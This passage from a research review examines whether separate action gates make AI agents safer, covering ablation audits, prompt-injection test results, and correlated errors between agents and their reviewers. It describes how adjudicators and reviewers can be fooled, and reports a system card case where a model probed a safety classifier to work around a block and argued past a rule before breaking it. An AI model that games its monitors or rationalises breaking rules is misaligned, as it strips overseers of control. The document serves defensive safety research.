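The formula has a weakness that the tests didn't probe, because they used AgentDojo's standard attacks rather than ones written to fool the adjudicator. If the language model rates an action's necessity at 0.75, that alone contributes 0.525, so the adjudicator approves the action even if the other three terms are zero. With that rating, a money transfer prompted by an untrusted source would pass. The model also receives the result of the previous tool call, where an injection is likely to be, so an attacker only needs to get it to give the transfer a high necessity rating.

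Removing the necessity score from the Kimi K2 version raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.53% to 4.95% and cut task completion under attack to 66.49%. Removing any other score raised the attack rate to 1.58% at most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Liang and colleagues gave all the missing weight to similarity, which then made up 80% of the total. The effect may be large partly because similarity is a bad basis for a decision.

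### Twenty-five modules that controlled nothing

Mondal and colleagues and Liang and colleagues each showed that their modules made a difference by removing them. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for someone else's work, an open agent system with 25 modules that had names such as "theory of mind", "global workspace" and "thalamic filter". For each module, their audit established what the code calculated, whether the result reached any output, and whether it had side effects.

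| Classification | Modules |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as keyword counts and preset numbers | 10 |
| Lacks the mechanism that defines the name | 3 |
| Placeholder | 2 |
| Real algorithm, but discarded or unconnected | 3 |
| Other, including a broken learning algorithm and decorative text | 7 |

Only three modules were labelled a "real algorithm", and none of them affected what the system did. Overall, the results of 18 modules never reached an output. Four others supplied only decorative text or unused data, and two did calculations that the system discarded or replaced with a fake success result. The last one calculated seven intermediate results, then called a language model without using any of them.

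Some of the code ran but had no effect. The "nine-state controller" calculated gates that were supposed to adjust its output but never used them, so changing the gates left the output identical to the last bit. A module for balancing the brain's two hemispheres returned 0.5 for each of five different settings. The global workspace is named after a theory in which mental contents compete for access to a shared space that broadcasts the winner. In this system, 200 different contents produced the same "consciousness score" of 0.3867.

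The thalamic filter is the most worrying example for anyone designing a gate, because it showed the software equivalent of a trigger failure. It had connections to four other modules but never called them, and signals marked as emergencies never triggered the system's "constitution check".

Chen and colleagues wrote down 61 criteria for the results before running experiments on 11 of these modules and one from a second system. The experiments confirmed 53 criteria and falsified five, and the other three were partly confirmed or ambiguous. The experiments never contradicted the verdicts from reading the code. This matters because language models did the initial reading, and nobody had measured how consistent their verdicts were.

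Two modules performed better after repair, which showed that the audit could produce positive results. A planning module solved only one of 36 test problems as supplied, but all 36 after the researchers fixed five faults. Connecting the nine-state controller's discarded gates cut its error by 52% on a task chosen to suit it. The causal reasoning module had nothing comparable to repair because it lacked the operations that define causal reasoning.

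The second system used a real mathematical measure of how strongly its parts were integrated, with a sound test for ruling out chance results. But the running system did not apply the test to its winning measurement, and it labelled random noise as integrated. When Chen and colleagues ran the test separately, it correctly rejected the noise.

Two systems are too few to show how common these faults are, and most of the 25 modules weren't meant to restrain actions. But the audit shows that documentation and activity logs are poor evidence of control, because a module can appear in both and still have no effect on what the agent does.

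### Removing the information that should decide an action

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) applies the logic of a lesion study to the information an agent acts on. For example, if a veto in an agent's record controls whether the agent makes a payment, removing the veto should change the agent's choice, while changing an irrelevant detail should not. Jia calls this dependence "causal state binding" and says the study offers no evidence that the agents resemble brains or think like people.

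In the main experiment, the model had six possible answers: choose option A, choose option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the output as invalid. Jia fixed the correct answer in advance and did not show it to the model. The score for each component was

share of correct answers when the relevant information changed − share of unnecessary changes when only irrelevant information changed.

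A model would score 1 if it always responded to a veto and never to irrelevant details, and 0 if it ignored both. On each of seven sets of prompts, the version with the veto component scored at least 0.992 higher on vetoes than the version without it.

That is almost as large as the difference between perfect control and none, but the method makes it less surprising. Jia removed the component by stating in the prompt which components were switched off, so the model may simply have followed that instruction. This is more like asking a volunteer to ignore stop signals than damaging the part of the brain that responds to them.

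In a later experiment, Jia removed the field that determined the correct choice and left the surrounding context. Qwen 2.5 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.998 with the field and 0.037 without it. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the model probably fell back on a default answer that was usually wrong.

This result shows that the model's choices depended on that field and that the model couldn't reconstruct the answer from the rest of the prompt. It doesn't identify a mechanism for control inside the model, because anyone would struggle to follow an instruction that had been removed.

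The measured effect also depends on how much the experimenter removes. Less thorough removals, tested on four models, reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.041, probably because the remaining text still gave the answer away. Someone who had tried only those removals might have concluded that the field hardly mattered.

Scrambling the deciding field was more revealing than deleting it. Jia gave models the field from a different event, like giving a refund agent another customer's approval. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. When a simple program checked whether the field belonged to the current event and deferred the action if it didn't, the rate fell to 3.3% for both models. The check required no extra model call, and accuracy stayed at 100% when the prompt contained only an irrelevant distraction.

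All of these experiments used short lists of fixed actions, whereas a real agent can write almost any command. Jia also asked six models to identify the files that needed changing in 300 software problems. A guard reduced violations of hard constraints, such as naming files that didn't exist, by 18.4 percentage points, and the models found the right files about as often as before. The models didn't have to repair the software, so this was not a full test of a working agent.

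### A removal test for executive modules

These studies suggest testing any module that is supposed to control an agent by removing it and checking whether the agent carries out more forbidden actions while understanding what it reads as well as before. If forbidden actions don't increase, the module wasn't preventing them in that test. If they increase but comprehension also gets worse, the increase may come from misunderstanding rather than a loss of control.

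Mondal and colleagues' Monitor and Liang and colleagues' system, CCA, pass the first part. Illegal moves rose from zero to 31% without the Monitor, and successful attacks on Kimi K2 rose from 0.53% to 29.50% without CCA. Neither study measured comprehension separately. Kimi K2 completed slightly more tasks without CCA when it wasn't under attack, so its comprehension probably didn't depend on CCA. To test this directly, researchers could ask the agent, with and without the module, what each document requested and whether the rules allowed it.

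The experimenter should count proposed actions separately from completed ones. If the agent proposes the same actions after the module is removed but more of the forbidden ones take effect, the module was blocking actions at release. If the agent also proposes more forbidden actions, the module was influencing selection, as the supervisory system does in Norman and Shallice's model. Removing Bandara and colleagues' rules would probably produce the second pattern, because the agent applies them in its own reasoning.

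A gate that ignores its rules can pass a careless version of this test. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 20 of them forbidden, and the gate blocks half of all actions at random. It lets through 10 forbidden actions instead of 20, and comprehension stays the same, but it also blocks 40 of the 80 harmless actions. Giving the gate the rules for a different task would expose the problem, because its decisions would stay random, whereas a gate that used its rules would make different decisions.

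Engineers can also test the other half of the double dissociation, for which the evidence from patients is thin. They could replace the model that reads documents with a much weaker one and leave the gate unchanged. If the agent then misreports the contents of its emails but still can't carry out forbidden actions, control has survived a loss of comprehension.

The test is harder to interpret if the agent never proposes a forbidden action, because removing even an excellent gate then changes nothing. Engineers can avoid this problem by inserting forbidden tool calls themselves, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its testers' permission prompts. They should insert them through every route by which the agent can reach a tool, since a gate that works on one route may not run on another.

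## How much must an action gate understand, and could training make it unnecessary?

The usual argument for giving an agent a separate gate has four premises:

1. Agents have to read untrusted text.
2. Untrusted text can steer a model that reads it.
3. Untrusted text can't directly steer a component that never reads it.
4. Such a component can still judge actions well.

If all four hold, developers should put a component of this kind between the model and its tools.

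The first premise is true of most useful agents, since they read email, browse the web or install software that strangers wrote. Even an agent that reads only what its user sends will often see other people's text, because users paste it in.

There is good evidence for the second premise. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse a public contest to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. But the premise doesn't specify how often attacks succeed. An agent hijacked by one attack in a million needs a gate much less than an agent hijacked by one in ten, so better training could weaken the argument for a gate without making any premise false.

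The last two premises are harder to satisfy together, because text that could mislead a gate may also contain the evidence it needs.

### What reaches a gate that never reads the email

The third premise depends on the word "directly". A gate that never reads an email still receives a tool call from a model that did. The email may have influenced both the action the model chose and the action's arguments, such as the recipient, the file or the job number.

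A call's arguments can also contain text aimed at the gate. If an agent proposes to send a message that quotes an attacker's email, a classifier judging the call has to read the quotation. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to detect injections, and found that the text being scored could contain instructions aimed at the model. Simpler classifiers don't follow instructions and so lack this weakness, but they missed more of the direct attacks.

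Some harm is also visible only across several calls. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, then sends the summary through an outside email service. A gate that judged each step separately would probably approve both, even if together they sent private details out of the company. To catch this, the gate needs a record of what the agent has already read. Ordinary software can keep that record, so catching this kind of harm requires memory more than comprehension.

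### Three gates and one cancelled job

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job." The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Suppose the user, Priya, owns job 4812, her colleague Tom owns job 4821, and the two jobs have nearly the same name. The agent proposes to cancel 4821.

A fixed rule could allow the agent to cancel only jobs that belong to its user. The gate looks up the owner of job 4821 in the cluster's records, finds Tom and blocks the call. It needs no language comprehension, and nothing anyone writes in a job's name can change the result. But if Priya has two jobs of her own and the agent picks the wrong one, the rule allows the cancellation. The rule also blocks the agent if Tom has asked Priya to cancel his job.

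A classifier with restricted input, like the original version of auto mode, receives Priya's request and the proposed command. It can tell that she wants a job cancelled and that the command cancels one. But it can't tell whose job it is, because "cancel 4812" and "cancel 4821" look equally plausible without the list. If it blocks a share b of such commands, it will block the same share of the correct ones and let through 1 − b of the wrong ones:

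false positive rate + false negative rate = b + (1 − b) = 1.

A more intelligent classifier could choose a different b, but it couldn't reduce the sum. Anthropic's policy is to block in this situation, which protects Tom but also stops an agent that has found the right job. If Priya says "cancel 4812", both error rates can fall to zero, because the classifier only has to compare two numbers.

A classifier with full input also reads the job list, so it can detect that 4821 is Tom's, or that Priya has two jobs and the agent should ask which one she means. But other people named the jobs on that list. Someone could call one "priya-old-run-safe-to-cancel", and a name that misled the agent might also mislead the gate. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex is closer to this design. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk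 action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead this reviewer into approving commands.

In Priya's case, a program could look up the job's owner and pass the name to the restricted classifier, because somebody can anticipate that ownership will matter. For a request like "clear out whatever we no longer need", the facts the gate should have are much harder to anticipate.

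### Judging permission when the evidence is there

The fourth premise holds up better when the gate receives clear evidence about permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios that each place one operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund might have an active authorisation in one context and a revoked one in another, so a gate can't pass by learning that refunds are dangerous.

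Two of the eight gates tested were right on all 160 cases, including Qwen3.5 27B, a general model with the policy in its prompt. Qwen3Guard, which is trained to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. An action gate therefore needs to understand who may do what. The test favoured the gates, though, because each context contained the relevant evidence and nobody was trying to deceive them.

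Knowing the user's request helps a model detect injections only up to a point. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) asked two general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find injections in tool results, and told them what the user wanted. With the false positive rate held at 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections. But one model caught only 1% of a group of injections relevant to the user's task. The models judged tool results rather than actions, but a gate that compares actions with the user's request could have the same difficulty.

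### The case for leaving judgement to the model

On the rival view, the judgement belongs in the agent. The agent has context that a gate lacks, including the job list and its own reasons for choosing 4821. It can also replace a bad action with a better one, which a gate can't do. Good judgement in the agent could also prevent harm done through actions that a gate would rightly permit, such as a false statement in a report the agent is supposed to write.

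This is roughly how we treat trusted employees. The drive-through worker in Schneier and Raghavan's example doesn't need a supervisor to stop them each time they reach for the till. Trębacz and colleagues hope agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, and write that agents themselves should have the robustness and common sense they want from monitors. They place this in the "far future", which they say in a footnote may mean late 2026.

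For now they defend a separate reviewer, because developers train the main agent to finish its task. That training pushes the agent to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer has a narrower job, and developers can test and improve it separately.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 contains examples of this pressure. When a classifier wrongly blocked a code change proposed by an early version, the model ran the classifier on its own machine and fed it parts of the change to find out what had triggered the block and work around it. In another case, Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain command. The model mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, argued that it couldn't really apply, and then broke it. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. But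 a model that can reason well about a rule can also find arguments for breaking it, and a separate gate can block the action regardless of those arguments.

### The Trajectory Labs test

The best evidence for the rival view comes from a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which they did not show to Anthropic, and hid instructions in material the agent would read. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. They ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model, in Claude Code and Codex.

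| Agent | Success without automatic review | Success with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Without review, 137 of the 720 attacks on Sol succeeded. The Claude average is equivalent to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if it covers the same three models. The products differ in other ways, but most of this gap probably comes from how the companies trained their models. Claude resisted the attacks far better without a gate than Sol did with one.

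The difference between the two columns is the evidence for gating. Codex's reviewer cut successful attacks on Sol by 69%, from 137 to 42, which is useful but still leaves many. The zero for Claude is weak evidence of the quality of auto mode's gate, because only about two attacks were left for it to stop.

The testers had optimised their attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against any model in the table. The comparison still isn't neutral, because CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on less robust ones, while attacks developed against less robust models worked on robust ones much less often. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, we should expect attacks optimised against Opus 4.7 to fail on them. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 or Sol might do considerably better.

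It is safer to count scenarios than runs, because ten runs of one scenario are not independent tests. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% of such scenarios. The testers used their own connection to the browser, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

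Results for the same model vary a great deal between tests, and the safer model in one of the two tests below is the less safe one in the other. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, as reported by TechRepublic, 3.77% succeeded against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. On the benchmark in the Opus 5 system card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 43.9% against Luna.

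### A test where the safeguards had more to do

Anthropic's browser test in the same system card is more informative about safeguards, because some of the models were easy to fool. It used 129 environments with attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per attack. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Success without safeguards | Success with auto mode |
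|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced successful attempts in the browser test from about 406 to one. It contributed more here than in the Trajectory Labs test, but part of the reduction came from the probes, which warn the agent about suspicious text before it acts, rather than from the gate. In a separate coding test, the probes alone cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. The blocking classifier probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement in the browser test, though the two tests used different attacks.

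Training made a large difference too, since Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8. But the benefits can be uneven. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser. A developer who tested only the coding agent might have concluded that Mythos 5 no longer needed a gate.

Injection is also only one reason an agent might do something harmful. Anthropic lists three others: overeagerness, honest mistakes and a model that pursues goals of its own. The agent that chose the wrong job to cancel had not fallen for an attack, so resistance to injection wouldn't have helped.

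Simon Willison, who proposed separating the planner from the reader, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results, and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Restricting access this way would limit the damage from a mistake by either the agent or the gate.

### When the agent and the gate are wrong together

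A gate is most useful if it succeeds where the agent fails. The chance that a harmful action takes effect is

P(agent proposes it) × P(gate misses it, given that the agent proposed it).

Suppose an agent is fooled by 5% of attacks and its gate misses 10% of dangerous actions in general. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks will get past both. If the gate instead misses half of the dangerous actions the agent attempts after being fooled, 2.5% will. Testing each component separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

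Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. Using a more accurate model as the gate may therefore reduce the gate's errors but make the remaining ones more like the agent's.

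Agents' failures overlap most when the agents are copies of one model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were the same Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where either did. Some tasks may have been hard for any model, but replacing the second agent with a different model weakened the association between the agents' failures. Choosing that different model from another company made no further detectable difference.

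Even comparing two models catches only some errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), classifiers used models' internal states to predict whether claims were true. Disagreement between the predictions from two models exposed only about two fifths of the errors made using the more accurate model. In the other cases, both predictions were wrong in the same way.

These studies tested answers and tasks rather than decisions to approve an action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, asking ten models to rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where the action took place. Models were often more lenient in the follow-up. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an injected instruction. The effect was strongest when a model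 judged something it had just produced.

Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The leniency seems to come from continuing the conversation, and developers can largely avoid it by starting a new one. This is a reason to give the gate its own inputs even if it shares the agent's parameters.

The Trajectory Labs results hint that a deployed gate can share its agent's errors. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that Codex's reviewer caught 99.3% of artificial injection cases in the categories they considered most serious. Yet in July, attacks on Sol succeeded 31% as often with the reviewer as without it. One explanation is that attacks that fool Sol also tend to produce actions its reviewer approves. But the two tests used different attacks and different versions of the software, and some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer,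 which checks only actions that leave the sandbox.

A better experiment would collect the harmful calls an agent makes after falling for an attack, then give them to two gates, one built on the agent's own model and one on a different model. Each gate would judge every call with and without the text that fooled the agent. If the gate built on the agent's model did worse than the other only when it received that text, restricting its inputs would be enough. If it also did worse without the text, developers would have a reason to use a different model.

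### The costs of a gate

A second check can block far more good actions than bad ones. Jing and colleagues also tested gates on 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from existing permission software. Qwen3.5 27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second reviewer, OpenAI's Safeguard model, removed the wrong approval but vetoed 171 legitimate requests. The one wrong approval would have to be very harmful to justify that many vetoes.

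A gate can also appear strict because it is broken. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model for a detailed written review, the program couldn't read the format of most replies and blocked those operations by default. In one such run, the gate let through none of the forbidden operations but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. After the researchers forced the replies into the right format, it still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the permitted ones.

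People who are often blocked unnecessarily may remove the protection. Before Codex had its reviewer, some OpenAI employees had approved every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Blocking can also do direct harm. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported getting malicious code past Claude Code's auto mode in August. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, notes that in a few runs the gate then blocked Claude's attempt to shut that code down.

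Delay matters less if the gate reviews only the actions that need review. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person had to step in only three times. A review can still time out, and Codex then notifies the agent that the timeout does not prove the action was unsafe.

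It can also become unclear who is responsible for a harmful action when the agent proposed it, the reviewer approved it and the user asked for something vaguely similar. Codex makes the user's part clearer by limiting an override to one retry of one exact action. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer also checks that retry and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

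Developers may also put less effort into training an agent once a gate is catching its mistakes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with an outside system that enforced rules on their tool calls. The system reduced information leaks in all six but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. Such an agent would be as dangerous as before if someone connected it to a tool the gate didn't cover.
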